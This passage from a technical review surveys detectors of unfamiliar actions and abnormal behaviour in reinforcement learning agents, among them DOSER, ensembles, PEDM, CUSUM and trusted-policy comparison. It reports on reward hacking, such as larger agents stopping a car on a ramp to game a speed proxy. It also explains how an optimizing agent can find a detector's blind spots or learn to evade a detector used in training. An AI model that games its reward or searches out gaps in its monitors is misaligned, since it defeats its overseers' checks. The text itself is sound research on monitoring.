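3. measure the distance between its answer and a.

An example with an ideal denoiser shows why this works. The denoiser outputs the average of all recorded actions that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. If a usual cut, 3 mm to the right of the artery, gets 0.5 mm of noise at noise level 1, the denoiser receives 3.5 mm and outputs 3.1 mm, an error of 0.1 mm. If a cut through the artery, at 0 mm, gets the same noise, the denoiser receives 0.5 mm. Nobody cuts there, so the noisy action probably came from a cut on the right, and the denoiser outputs 2.1 mm, an error of 2.1 mm.

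However, the noise level has to suit the data. At noise level 10, a typical disturbance of 10 mm hides the difference between left and right, and the denoiser outputs a value close to the overall average. The artery then has an error of 0.9 and the usual cut 1.9, so the ranking is reversed. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring the error at several random noise levels, which they say makes the score more robust.

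They set the threshold at a percentile of the errors on the training data. For most of their datasets they use the 99th percentile, which flags 1% of recorded actions, and for some that include expert behaviour they use the 80th, which flags 20%. They explain that a low threshold suits narrow datasets because a high one might let unfamiliar actions through.

The simplest test of DOSER uses an agent that moves along a line. Its position lies between −10 and 10, each step is between −1 and 1, and its reward is higher the closer it gets to 0. The "expert" dataset randomly changes the best step by up to 0.05, and the "medium" dataset changes it by up to 0.5. Each contains 500,000 steps. Four detectors scored every combination of position and step. DOSER separated recorded from unrecorded steps across all these combinations. A conditional autoencoder was less accurate, and two methods based on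 model uncertainty, an ensemble of five models and Monte Carlo dropout, were less accurate still. The results are colour maps without error rates, so they show the order of the methods but not the size of the differences.

Wang and colleagues tested DOSER on simulated robots, using 5,000 recorded actions and 5,000 unfamiliar ones made by adding noise to the recorded ones. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, DOSER falsely flagged 43 of the recorded actions. It detected 58% of the altered actions at a noise scale of 0.5, 97% at a scale of 1 and all of them at a scale of 5. Detection at a scale of 5 is easy because the controls in these tasks run only from −1 to 1. The result at 0.5 is more relevant to an agent that departs moderately from its data.

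On artificial data with a known density, DOSER's errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the negative log-likelihood. So DOSER may be a better way to measure how rare an action is, but it still measures only rarity.

### Disagreement between models

An ensemble consists of several networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights, and sometimes from different samples of the data. They may predict Q-values, or the next state, in which case they are called dynamics models. Where there is plenty of data, they all have to fit it and so end up with similar predictions. Elsewhere, nothing forces them to agree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard formulas for M networks with predictions f₁ to f_M:

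μ(s, a) = average of the predictions

u(s, a) = average of ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

Suppose five Q-networks estimate the value of two radiation doses:

| | Five estimates | Average | u | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | 7.8, 8.1, 8.0, 7.9, 8.2 | 8.0 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Ten times the usual dose | 20, −35, 4, −60, 11 | −12 | 928 | 30 |

If the agent had used a single network, that network might have output 20, and the agent would have chosen the higher dose. The disagreement within the ensemble shows that 20 is little better than a guess.

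Disagreement is meant to measure ignorance, which more data would reduce, and not randomness, which would remain. (The technical terms are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.) A thoroughly studied drug that cures exactly half of all patients has a random outcome, but nobody is ignorant about it. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, use a formula that separates the two:

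ignorance = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. If two models both give the studied drug a 50% chance of success, the average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the ignorance is 0. If one model is certain that a new drug works and the other is certain that it fails, the average is again 50% with an entropy of 1 bit, but the individual entropies are 0, so the ignorance is 1 bit. A detector that used only the average would treat the two drugs alike.

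In practice, the two are easily mixed up. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a popular score in which each dynamics model predicts its own standard deviation σᵢ(s, a), and the detector takes the largest:

u(s, a) = max ‖σᵢ(s, a)‖

The studied drug would score high here even if all the models agreed about it, because each would correctly predict a wide range of outcomes. Also, according to the paper, the predicted uncertainty may not match the real dynamics outside the data.

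Wang and colleagues attribute the ensemble's poor result in their navigation test to the same confusion, but there is another possible explanation. In that task, the next position is simply the old position plus the step, and a network may learn this rule from a narrow range of steps and apply it correctly to others. The models would then agree about steps that nobody had taken because all their predictions were correct. That agreement is an error if the aim is to find unrecorded actions, but not if the aim is to find actions with unknown effects.

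Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation than training several networks. It runs one network many times on the same input, randomly switching off some of its neurons each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier et al., 2020) compared it with ensembles of ten Q-value outputs that shared most of one network. Sedlmeier et al. trained agents to reach a goal in a small grid and to land a simulated rocket, then tested them on versions in which the start and goal or the landing pad had moved. They set the threshold at the average uncertainty on the training data plus one standard deviation, which would flag about 16% of familiar cases if the scores followed a bell curve.

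They report F1 scores, which combine the share of unfamiliar cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and reach 1 for a perfect detector. On the grid, the ensembles scored between 0.67 and 0.96 and improved as the changes became larger. Dropout scored between 0.02 and 0.74, with no clear relation to the size of the change. In one case, dropout's uncertainty estimate fell sharply as the environment moved further from training conditions and the agent did worse.

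Ensembles do not always outperform dropout. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed physical properties such as gravity in two balancing tasks and measured AUC, the probability that an unfamiliar case scores higher than a familiar one (0.5 is chance). In the pole-on-a-cart task, the best AUC was 0.993 for the ensemble and 0.78 for dropout. In the pendulum task, it was 0.62 for the ensemble and 0.73 for dropout. Each figure is the method's best result across many altered versions of the task, so average performance was lower.

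Policy entropy is cheaper still, because it needs only the agent's own action probabilities:

H(π(s)) = −Σ π(a|s) · ln π(a|s)

An agent that chooses one of four treatments 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.17, while an agent that chooses all four equally often has an entropy of 1.39. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, reasoned that training makes an agent more decisive in the states it encounters, so high entropy should indicate a new state. They tested this on a video game with new levels. Entropy had an AUC between 0.71 and 0.78 when computed from a copy of the agent saved after the first training update, but between 0.52 and 0.76 when computed from the fully trained agent, which is the one people would want to use.

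A more basic limitation of entropy is that it is computed per state, so every action in that state gets the same score. An agent that is certain acid is the best treatment has zero entropy, so entropy would not flag that action.

### Which signal works best

The most useful recent comparison is by Römer and colleagues, who tested whether the signals could predict that a robot was about to fail. Their policies refine random noise into a sequence of movements, like the policy that Zhou and colleagues steered with a critic. They fine-tuned two copies of each policy on the same data in different orders, and measured how much the copies disagreed about the direction of refinement at each step. They compared this disagreement with, among others, a density model of the robot's observations and the entropy of its planned movements. They set each detector's threshold using 10 to 20 successful runs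 per task.

The results cover simulated tasks and a real arm that stacked bowls and put a toy brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit in the background. Disagreement had a balanced accuracy of 72%, which is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it passed. The density model had 64% and the entropy of the movements 61%. Disagreement did better than the density model mainly because it raised fewer alarms about harmless novelty. It passed 81% of the successful runs, while the density model passed only 58% because it flagged fruit that did not affect the robot. These figures imply that the density model caught more of the failures, about 70% against 63%, but raised twice as many false alarms.

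These scores mostly assess the situation rather than a single proposed action, and copies of a policy can agree on a harmful action. Still, the experiment is a rare case in which researchers measured task failure, which is what people care about, and not just whether an input was new. Disagreement was better at detecting failure because a capable policy can handle many inputs absent from its training data. In Wang and colleagues' test, which aimed to find unrecorded steps, the ensemble did worse than reconstruction error. The two results don't conflict, because the best signal depends on whether the alarm is meant to flag actions nobody took or situations whose outcomes the models cannot predict.

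Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object more generally that a network trained to tell cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so it may classify an aeroplane as a cat with high confidence. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a detector based on its internal features could barely distinguish dogs from the training images, with an AUC of 0.54. They argue that ensembles and larger models do not solve the problem, and that density models have their own limitations. Their experiments used image classifiers, but the argument seems to apply to Q-networks, which learn only the features that help them predict rewards. If every liquid in the surgical records was a harmless antiseptic, five networks might all treat acid as another antiseptic and rate it as safe.

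### What a threshold costs

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 99% of harmful actions and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are correct.

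In general, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, c the share of these that the detector catches and f the share of harmless actions that it flags, then

share of alarms that are right = c · p / (c · p + f · (1 − p))

DOSER's measured error rates lead to a similar result, if one assumes that the harmful actions resemble the altered actions in the test and are as rare as in the example:

| Noise added in the test | Harmful actions caught, per million actions | False alarms, per million actions | Alarms that are right |
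|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58 | 8,599 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 97 | 8,599 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 100 | 8,599 | 1.1% |

In the test itself, at least 98% of the alarms were right because half of the actions had been altered. Catching all of the harmful actions instead of 58% would make little difference to the last column, which depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. That rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be right. Setting a threshold for so low a rate takes a lot of data, since a sample of 5,000 familiar actions would probably contain at most one above the threshold.

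Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a surgeon spends a minute checking each alarm, the detector in the first example requires 102 minutes of checking for every harmful action it stops, which is worthwhile if the action would have killed a patient. But if every alarm shuts the agent down and a full run takes 1,000 actions, almost no run would finish, because a 1% rate produces an average of ten false alarms per 1,000 actions. Detectors that combine evidence over many steps can reduce this problem.

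The calculation so far counts every alarm about a harmless action as a detector error, but some of these actions really are new. Suppose that among 10,000 actions, one is new and harmful and 20 are new and harmless. A perfect detector of new actions would raise 21 alarms, only one of them for a harmful action, and measuring novelty more accurately could not improve that ratio.

### Searching for the detector's blind spots

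Error rates from a test are also reliable only if the agent's actions resemble those in the test, which may not hold once the agent takes the detector into account. Suppose an agent overrates 1,000 harmful treatments, and a detector catches 990 of them. If the agent proposed one of the 1,000 at random, the detector would stop it 99% of the time. But if the agent picks the treatment it rates highest among those that don't trigger an alarm, it will choose one of the ten that the detector misses, unless it rates a harmless treatment higher. The detector would then stop none of the harmful treatments the agent proposes, despite having caught 99% of them in testing.

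Subtracting the score from the value instead of using a threshold has the same weakness. The agent then maximises

Q(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1, an overrated dose with a value of 20 and an uncertainty of 30 gets −10, and the agent avoids it. But another overrated dose with a value of 18, on which the networks happen to agree to within 0.5, gets 17.5 and beats the usual dose at about 8. The optimizer's curse now applies to errors in the detector as well as to errors in the Q-values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same warning about dynamics models, noting that a slightly wrong model can become dangerously wrong when a policy optimises against it.

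Bouman and Heskes show how easily a search can find such blind spots. They trained an autoencoder to compress images of the digits 4, 5 and 7 into two numbers each. They then decoded a grid of values for the two numbers into images and measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt each one. One image, which did not look like any of the three digits, had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any real digit was 8.47, so a detector would have rated the image as more normal than all of the training data. For an autoencoder trained on 0 and 1, they found a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, against at least 1.61 for real ones. For larger networks, where a grid would take too long, they suggest following the gradient of the error. Many agents also learn to choose actions by following a gradient.

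These searches optimized only against the detector, whereas an agent also looks for actions with high estimated value, which doesn't necessarily make it safer. The robot in the earlier example could bend both joints to 90 degrees without raising the autoencoder's error. If larger movements have higher estimated values, searching for high-value actions leads the agent toward ones the autoencoder misses.

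A detector used in training also becomes poor evidence about the result. Wang and colleagues penalise actions that DOSER flags as detrimental, and report that the share of familiar actions rises as training continues. This rise could mean that the agent moved closer to its data, but it could also mean that the agent learned to exploit DOSER's errors, because DOSER itself decided which actions counted as familiar. A second detector that was not used in training could distinguish these explanations if it did not make the same errors. It would lose this advantage if developers kept retraining the agent until the second detector also stopped flagging its actions.

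## Detecting abnormal behaviour over whole runs and whole policies

A detector that scores one proposed action at a time ignores what the agent did before and what happens afterwards. A worn joint may change each of a robot's movements too little to raise an alarm, but the change becomes obvious over a hundred movements. Runtime detectors monitor a deployed agent step by step and use evidence that builds up over many steps. They usually compare the agent with its own normal runs, so they detect when something has changed but miss bad behaviour that was there all along. Comparing the agent with a trusted second policy can reveal that behaviour too.

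### Comparing predictions with results

One way to notice a change is to predict the result of each action and check the prediction. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, do this with a detector called PEDM:

1. The trained agent runs in its normal environment, and the detector records every state, action and next state.
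2. Five networks learn from these records to predict a probability distribution for the next state.
3. After deployment, the detector draws 200 predictions from each network whenever the agent chooses an action.
4. The agent acts, and the detector measures how far each of the 1,000 predictions was from the actual next state.
5. The smallest of these errors is the score, and a score above the threshold raises an alarm.

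The detector uses the smallest error because one correct prediction shows that the result was possible. If a drug cures half of all patients, some of the 1,000 predictions will be cures and others failures, so the detector flags neither outcome.

Haider and colleagues also tested disagreement among the same five networks as a score, using four simulated tasks in which they disturbed the robot, for example by making it heavier or pushing it. Disagreement had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.74, compared with 0.85 to 0.96 for prediction error. They suspect that the networks often make the same confident mistake, which can be detected only by comparing their predictions with the actual result. That result is available only after the action, so in the cancer example, a detector trained on the surgeons' records would register the unexpected effect of acid only after the patient had been injured. Prediction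 error is more useful when damage builds up over many steps.

The figures above are for severe disturbances, which changed a quantity such as the robot's mass by up to 100%. With changes of about 1%, PEDM's AUC fell to between 0.47 and 0.58, close to chance. Haider and colleagues consider this acceptable because such small changes hardly affected the agents' rewards. They think a detector should react to changes that the agent cannot handle, which is closer to what people care about than novelty. However, PEDM does not measure whether the agent can handle a change. Its highest AUC, 0.96, was on a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, even though the severe disturbances reduced the reward there by only 2%.

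Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Setting it to the largest error in a held-out set of normal runs worked well for the pole task, with an F1 score of 0.92, but poorly for a running robot, with 0.60. The running task had 1,000 steps per run instead of 200, so its normal data contained more rare spikes, and the largest spike made the threshold too high. The average error was a better threshold for the robot, with an F1 score of 0.83, but it scored only 0.62 on the pole task.

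### Adding up weak evidence

PEDM judges each step separately. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one step to the next:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

Here eₜ is the anomaly score at step t, ν is its normal average, and k is a small allowance for chance variation. Suppose ν is 1, k is 0.2 and the alarm sounds when g reaches 6. During a normal run, g loses 0.2 per step on average and stays near zero. A single score of 4 adds 2.8 to g, which takes about 14 normal steps to disappear. If a worn joint raises the average score from 1 to 1.5, g gains 0.3 per step on average and reaches 6 after about 20 steps, even though no single score was unusual.

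Nasvytis and colleagues also use the sum to control false alarms over a whole run. They record the highest value of g in each of a set of normal runs, then set the threshold so that only 1% of those runs should exceed it. This interrupts one normal run in a hundred, whereas a 1% false alarm rate per action would interrupt almost every long run.

The sum depends on the quality of the scores added together, and Nasvytis and colleagues point out that prediction error may miss disturbances that are slight at every step but follow a pattern over time. To compute their own score, DEXTER, they take the last ten values of each sensor and calculate hundreds of statistics that describe the pattern, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores these statistics by splitting the data at random points and counting how many splits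 it takes to separate one case from the rest. Unusual cases tend to need fewer splits.

To test this, Nasvytis and colleagues trained agents with random noise in their sensors. Partway through a run, they made each noise value depend on an earlier one without changing the overall amount of noise. On the pole task with strong noise, DEXTER had an AUC of 0.93 and PEDM 0.60. With a CUSUM test added to both, DEXTER raised the alarm after 15 steps on average. PEDM averaged 199 steps in runs of about 200, so it almost never raised the alarm. PEDM did better when a strong constant force pushed the pole. It had an AUC of 1.0 and raised the alarm after about one step, while DEXTER had an AUC of 0.56 and raised no alarm before the end of the run. They suggest using both detectors.

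Most of DEXTER's statistics may be unnecessary. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced all 794 with two: the average of the last ten values, and how close the latest value is to the other nine. For example, the four-value windows 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 2, 0, 2 have the same average, but in the second the latest value is far from two of the others. The first statistic therefore detects a shift in level, and the second detects a change in shape. Training took about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes. DEEDEE matched or beat DEXTER in 7 of 12 tests with patterned noise in the sensors, and in 10 of 12 with patterned noise in the dynamics. It did much worse than PEDM on most of the severe disturbances of a reaching robot arm, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.72 against 0.95 to 0.99. One reason may be that neither DEEDEE nor DEXTER uses the agent's actions, so neither can detect whether a movement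 resulted from a command.

### A guaranteed detection rate

Prashant and colleagues try to guarantee how many unfamiliar transitions their detector will catch. Five conditional autoencoders each reconstruct the new state using the previous one. For a promised detection rate of 95%, the detector sets a threshold so that only 5% of the reconstruction errors from normal transitions fall below it. It raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition are above the threshold.

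If unfamiliar transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones, each of their errors will exceed the threshold at least 95% of the time. Errors on normal transitions will also exceed it 95% of the time. Requiring all five errors to exceed the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate to 77% if the errors are independent, but it can lower the detection rate in the same way. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate comes with a high false-alarm rate.

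The list also contains only normal transitions, so it cannot be used to predict how large the errors on unfamiliar ones will be. The guarantee fails if an autoencoder rebuilds an unfamiliar state very well, as in Bouman and Heskes's experiments. Normal data can support a guarantee about the rate of false alarms, but not about detection. If the threshold lies above 99% of the normal errors, about 1% of new errors will exceed it as long as conditions remain normal.

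The detector ranked transitions well, with an overall AUC of 0.76 to 0.88 on four simulated tasks. PEDM scored 0.65 to 0.80 in the same tests.

### What the benchmarks measure

*OOD-RL-Bench*, the moon-landing benchmark, introduces each anomaly a third of the way through a run and leaves it in place until the end. Mittag and colleagues found that comparing a detector's scores before and after that point can be badly misleading, because scores also change during a normal landing. One detector, which measures how quickly similar runs drift apart, had an AUC of 0.90 on this comparison, but it also had an AUC of 0.81 on runs with no anomaly. When the researchers instead compared each score with the score from a normal run at the same time step, the detector's AUC was 0.54.

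On this fairer comparison, PEDM had the highest average AUC over the nine anomalies, 0.87, followed by a set of time-series statistics with 0.84. A simple CUSUM test came last with 0.50. The averages conceal large differences between anomalies, and a high AUC did not always mean an early alarm:

| Anomaly | Best detector | AUC | Steps until its alarm (at most 334) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensors | Time-series statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
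| Engine control sticks | Density of states | 0.92 | 45 |
| Every movement is magnified | PEDM | 0.93 | 297 |
| Movements are gradually magnified | PEDM | 0.87 | 326 |
| Sensor readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.70 | 323 |
| Movements are magnified only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.64 | 334 |

PEDM's alarms came so late because the benchmark set the alarm threshold at the largest error in normal data. PEDM's scores rose when the dynamics changed, which is enough for a high AUC, but they rarely exceeded that threshold.

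In November 2026 the same researchers published a larger test, with fifteen detectors, six environments and ten separately trained agents in each. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, also proposed a new method. Some transitions are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, for instance when a robot's foot hits the ground. They therefore trained one network to predict the next state and another to work backwards to the previous one, and took the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

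i = log q(next state | state, action) − log q(state | next state, action)

If a normal footstep has log-likelihoods of −9 forwards and −8 backwards, the difference is only −1, even though both predictions were poor. The detector compares each difference with the usual difference at that time step and averages the deviations over the last 20 steps.

The method had the highest average AUC of the fifteen detectors, 0.958 against 0.917 for PEDM, and took less than a hundredth of the computing time. Mittag and colleagues also tested a simpler version without the backward network. Its AUC was 0.002 higher, which was not statistically significant, but it was significantly better on a second measure that gives more weight to whether alarms are correct. It also raised the alarm about two steps sooner, and they therefore recommend it. Averaging over time did help. A window of 20 steps raised the AUC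 from 0.93 to 0.97 for medium-sized anomalies, though it delayed detection by four steps. Comparing scores with the usual value for that time step also helped.

The test also shows how much an evaluation method can overstate a detector's performance. In a pilot study without matched time steps, using the agent's actions seemed to improve the AUC by 0.09, but in the full test the gain was 0.01. Eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find an anomaly in completely normal runs when the researchers compared late scores with early ones.

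The "action anomalies" in both tests are injected faults, so none of these results concerns actions that an agent chose because they earned a high reward. When the engine control sticks, the lander repeats an earlier command instead of following the agent's new one. The log records the new command rather than the engine that fired, so PEDM can detect the fault only through its effect on the lander's movement. The density detector does better because the lander soon ends up in unusual positions. In the last row of the table, the agent's choice of the main engine is normal, but the physics has changed.

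Suppose a lander learned in training to hover forever because its reward favoured staying upright. Detectors fitted to its own runs would classify hovering as normal, and a dynamics model would predict each moment of it accurately. One detector in the November test flags unusual combinations of state and action even if their results are predictable, which is closer to what is needed for judging an agent's choices. It came tenth, with an average AUC of 0.86, but the test contained only faults, so its rank is weak evidence of how well it would detect a harmful choice.

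### What an alarm can trigger

The usual responses to an alarm are to stop the agent, hand control to a person or switch to a simpler controller. Nasvytis and colleagues give as examples a self-driving car that parks at the side of the road and a computer system that raises its security level. Haider and colleagues emphasise that detecting a problem does not determine how to respond, and that a system needs a suitable fallback.

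How much harm an alarm prevents depends on more than the detector:

share of harm prevented = share of faults detected × share of those detected in time × share of those that the fallback handles

A system prevents 68% of the harm if its detector catches 95% of faults, 80% of those alarms come early enough, and the fallback works in 90% of those cases. Catching every fault would raise this only to 72%. The delay can matter as much as the detection rate. In the November test, the new method took 11 steps on average to raise an alarm. A car that makes 20 decisions per second and travels at 30 metres per second would cover about 17 metres in that time.

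Stopping may also be dangerous. A robot arm in a factory can usually stop safely, but a car in the fast lane cannot, and a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation leaves an open wound. The fallback has to work in the unfamiliar conditions that caused the alarm. If a sensor has failed, a simpler controller that relies on it will have the same problem. A person who takes over needs time to understand the situation. Mittag and colleagues add that false alarms cause unnecessary shutdowns and can teach operators to ignore the detector.

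An early alarm gives the fallback more time to act. When Haider and colleagues pushed a robot arm with increasing force, PEDM detected forces that had reduced the reward only slightly. But an agent can cause harm without any fault, so the absence of an alarm does not show that its ordinary behaviour is safe.

### How larger agents came to misbehave

Detecting problems in an agent's ordinary behaviour requires a different standard. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how agents come to exploit a faulty reward, then tried to detect this behaviour by comparing the agents with a trusted policy.

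The researchers used four simulated environments, in which agents drove cars in traffic, set restrictions during an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or played a video game about flying over a river. For each environment they defined a true reward, then gave the agents one of nine proxies for it. They trained networks of different sizes, the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and recorded whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

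| Environment | Fault in the proxy reward | True reward falls | Sudden change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Rewards high speed instead of short journeys | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | Gives too little weight to health | no | no |
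| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | yes | yes |
| Video game | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | no | no |
| Video game | Penalises shooting | no | no |
| Insulin | Measures health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of these cases it fell suddenly at a certain network size, because the larger agents had switched to a different strategy. Tests on slightly smaller agents would have given little warning.

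The clearest example is a road where cars join a highway from a ramp. The true goal is a short average journey time, and the proxy is a high average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and the agent controls one on the ramp. If it merges, the others slow from 25 to 22 metres per second and it drives at 20, so the average speed is 21.9. If it stops on the ramp, the others stay at 25 and the average is 23.8, so stopping scores higher on the proxy. Over one kilometre, however, the average journey takes 46 seconds if the agent merges and 67 seconds if it stops and takes ten minutes to cover the distance. In the experiment, smaller networks merged and larger ones stopped the car.

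As with the cleaning robot's schedule, no single action here is unusual. Braking on a ramp is normal, and it causes harm only because the vehicle never starts moving again.

Factors other than network size also lowered the true reward. In the traffic environment, agents that could control their acceleration more finely got about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. In the video game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, whereas larger networks had not lowered it. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy had a clear positive correlation with the true reward, which made it seem reasonable. The exception was the merge task with speed as the proxy.

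Some of the "falls" depend on the researchers' choice of true reward. In the epidemic, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because restrictions without visible signs of infection could cause public unrest, but many people might prefer it. With insulin, the larger agents reduced the patient's health risk, but the true reward fell because the treatment cost more. The researchers assumed $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. A doctor would hardly call this treatment unreasonable, though the extra cost may matter for a poor patient.

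### Comparing an agent with a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues turned five of these cases, four from traffic and one from the epidemic, into a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector receives an unknown policy and a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not optimal. It must decide whether the unknown policy is acceptable without seeing that policy's true reward. The trusted policies were small or medium-sized networks, because these had performed reasonably without exploiting the proxy. One of the researchers labelled the other policies by their true rewards and left out the ambiguous ones.

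Their detectors let the unknown policy run and pause at regular intervals to ask what the trusted policy would do in the same state. If P and Q are the two policies' action probabilities and M is their average, two possible distances are

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Hellinger distance = ½ Σ (√P − √Q)²

where KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and the sum runs over the possible actions. Suppose the unknown policy brakes with a probability of 90% and drives on with 10%, while the trusted policy does the reverse. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 0.69, and the Hellinger distance is 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector summarises the distances over a whole run by their mean or by their range, meaning the largest minus the smallest.

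| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, one goal underweighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, one goal underweighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
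| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The percentages are AUCs, so 50% is chance. The AUC of the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence ranged from 45.2% to 88.9%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Some differences are meaningless because there are so few policies. The first row has 7 problematic policies and 3 acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so an AUC of 81.0% means 17 correctly ranked pairs and 76.2% means 16. The gap in the last row is larger, at 19 correctly ranked pairs out of 42 against 37.

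Pan and colleagues do not explain why the range succeeds in some tasks where the mean fails, but a simple calculation suggests a reason. It uses three hypothetical policies, each compared with the trusted one at 100 points in a run. The first has a harmless difference in style, with a distance of 0.2 throughout. The second makes a harmful decision that lasts for five consecutive points, where the distance is 0.9, and otherwise stays at 0.02. The third behaves badly throughout, with a distance of 0.6.

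| Policy | Mean | Range | Highest average over ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless difference in style | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brief harmful decision | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Constant bad behaviour | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The brief harmful decision looks the least suspicious of the three when scored by the mean, because the 95 normal points dilute it. It stands out when scored by the range, but the range cannot separate constant bad behaviour from a difference in style. This example would fit the epidemic task if the large agent departed from the trusted policy mainly on the few days when it tightened restrictions early. It fits the merge task less well, since a car that stays on the ramp misbehaves for a long time. The distance may have varied in that task because the trusted policy would also wait whenever the highway was full.

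The last column uses an idea from later runtime detectors, which average scores over a short window. In this example it ranks both harmful policies above the harmless one. A window that was much too long would still hide a brief decision, and one that was too short would make the score sensitive to chance variation. Normal scores have also been found to drift during a run. If even acceptable policies differ more from the trusted one at the start of a run, the detector could compare each distance with the usual distance at that point. Estimating the usual distance would require several acceptable policies, which a developer also needs to choose a threshold.

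The comparison itself has two weaknesses that better summaries would not remove. First, the detector evaluates the trusted policy in the states that the unknown policy reaches, and some of these may be unlike any in the trusted policy's training. For example, a small network that always merged in training has never waited on a ramp for ten minutes, so its output there may not indicate sensible driving. Second, the trusted policy is only acceptable, so a large distance from it may mean that the unknown policy is better.

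The comparison has a practical advantage over a runtime alarm because developers can make it in simulation before they release the agent. Pan and colleagues also suggest using the detector during training to remove unwanted behaviour, but warn that it would then have to work against an agent that learns to evade it. Later researchers have used the same environments to train agents with a penalty on their distance from a trusted policy.

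## Training agents to avoid actions their data does not cover

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning build a preference for familiar actions into the training rule, whereas a runtime detector can catch a bad choice only after the agent has learned to make it. The rule can limit which actions the agent may choose, lower the estimated values of unfamiliar actions, or exclude those actions when estimating values. All three approaches protect against extrapolation error, but they also make it harder for the agent to find actions better than those in its training data.

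### Choosing among likely actions

BCQ, the algorithm from *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, limits the choice. In each state it proceeds as follows:

1. A generative network, trained to imitate the records, proposes n actions that are likely in this state.
2. Another network shifts each proposal by at most Φ, in whichever direction raises its Q-value.
3. The agent takes the shifted proposal with the highest Q-value.

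Suppose Φ is 0.5 mm in the example of the surgeons who cut about 3 mm to either side of an artery. A cut proposed at 3 mm can move only between 2.5 and 3.5 mm, so it cannot reach the artery at 0, however highly the Q-network rates a cut there. BCQ imitates the surgeons when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning as n grows and Φ approaches the full range of actions.

BCQ also uses these proposals to compute its Bellman targets, so that actions outside the data are less likely to inflate those targets. It trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate. If the networks output 20 and −35 for an action, and the lower estimate has a weight of 0.75, the combined estimate is −21.25.

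Fujimoto, Meger and Precup analysed problems with finitely many states and actions in which every action has a fixed outcome in each state. They proved that a policy's value is free of extrapolation error under every reward function exactly when the policy is batch-constrained, meaning that every state-action pair it reaches appears in the batch of records. One record of each pair is enough because the outcome never varies. If the batch consists of complete runs, Q-learning restricted to recorded actions finds the best batch-constrained policy, which does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state.

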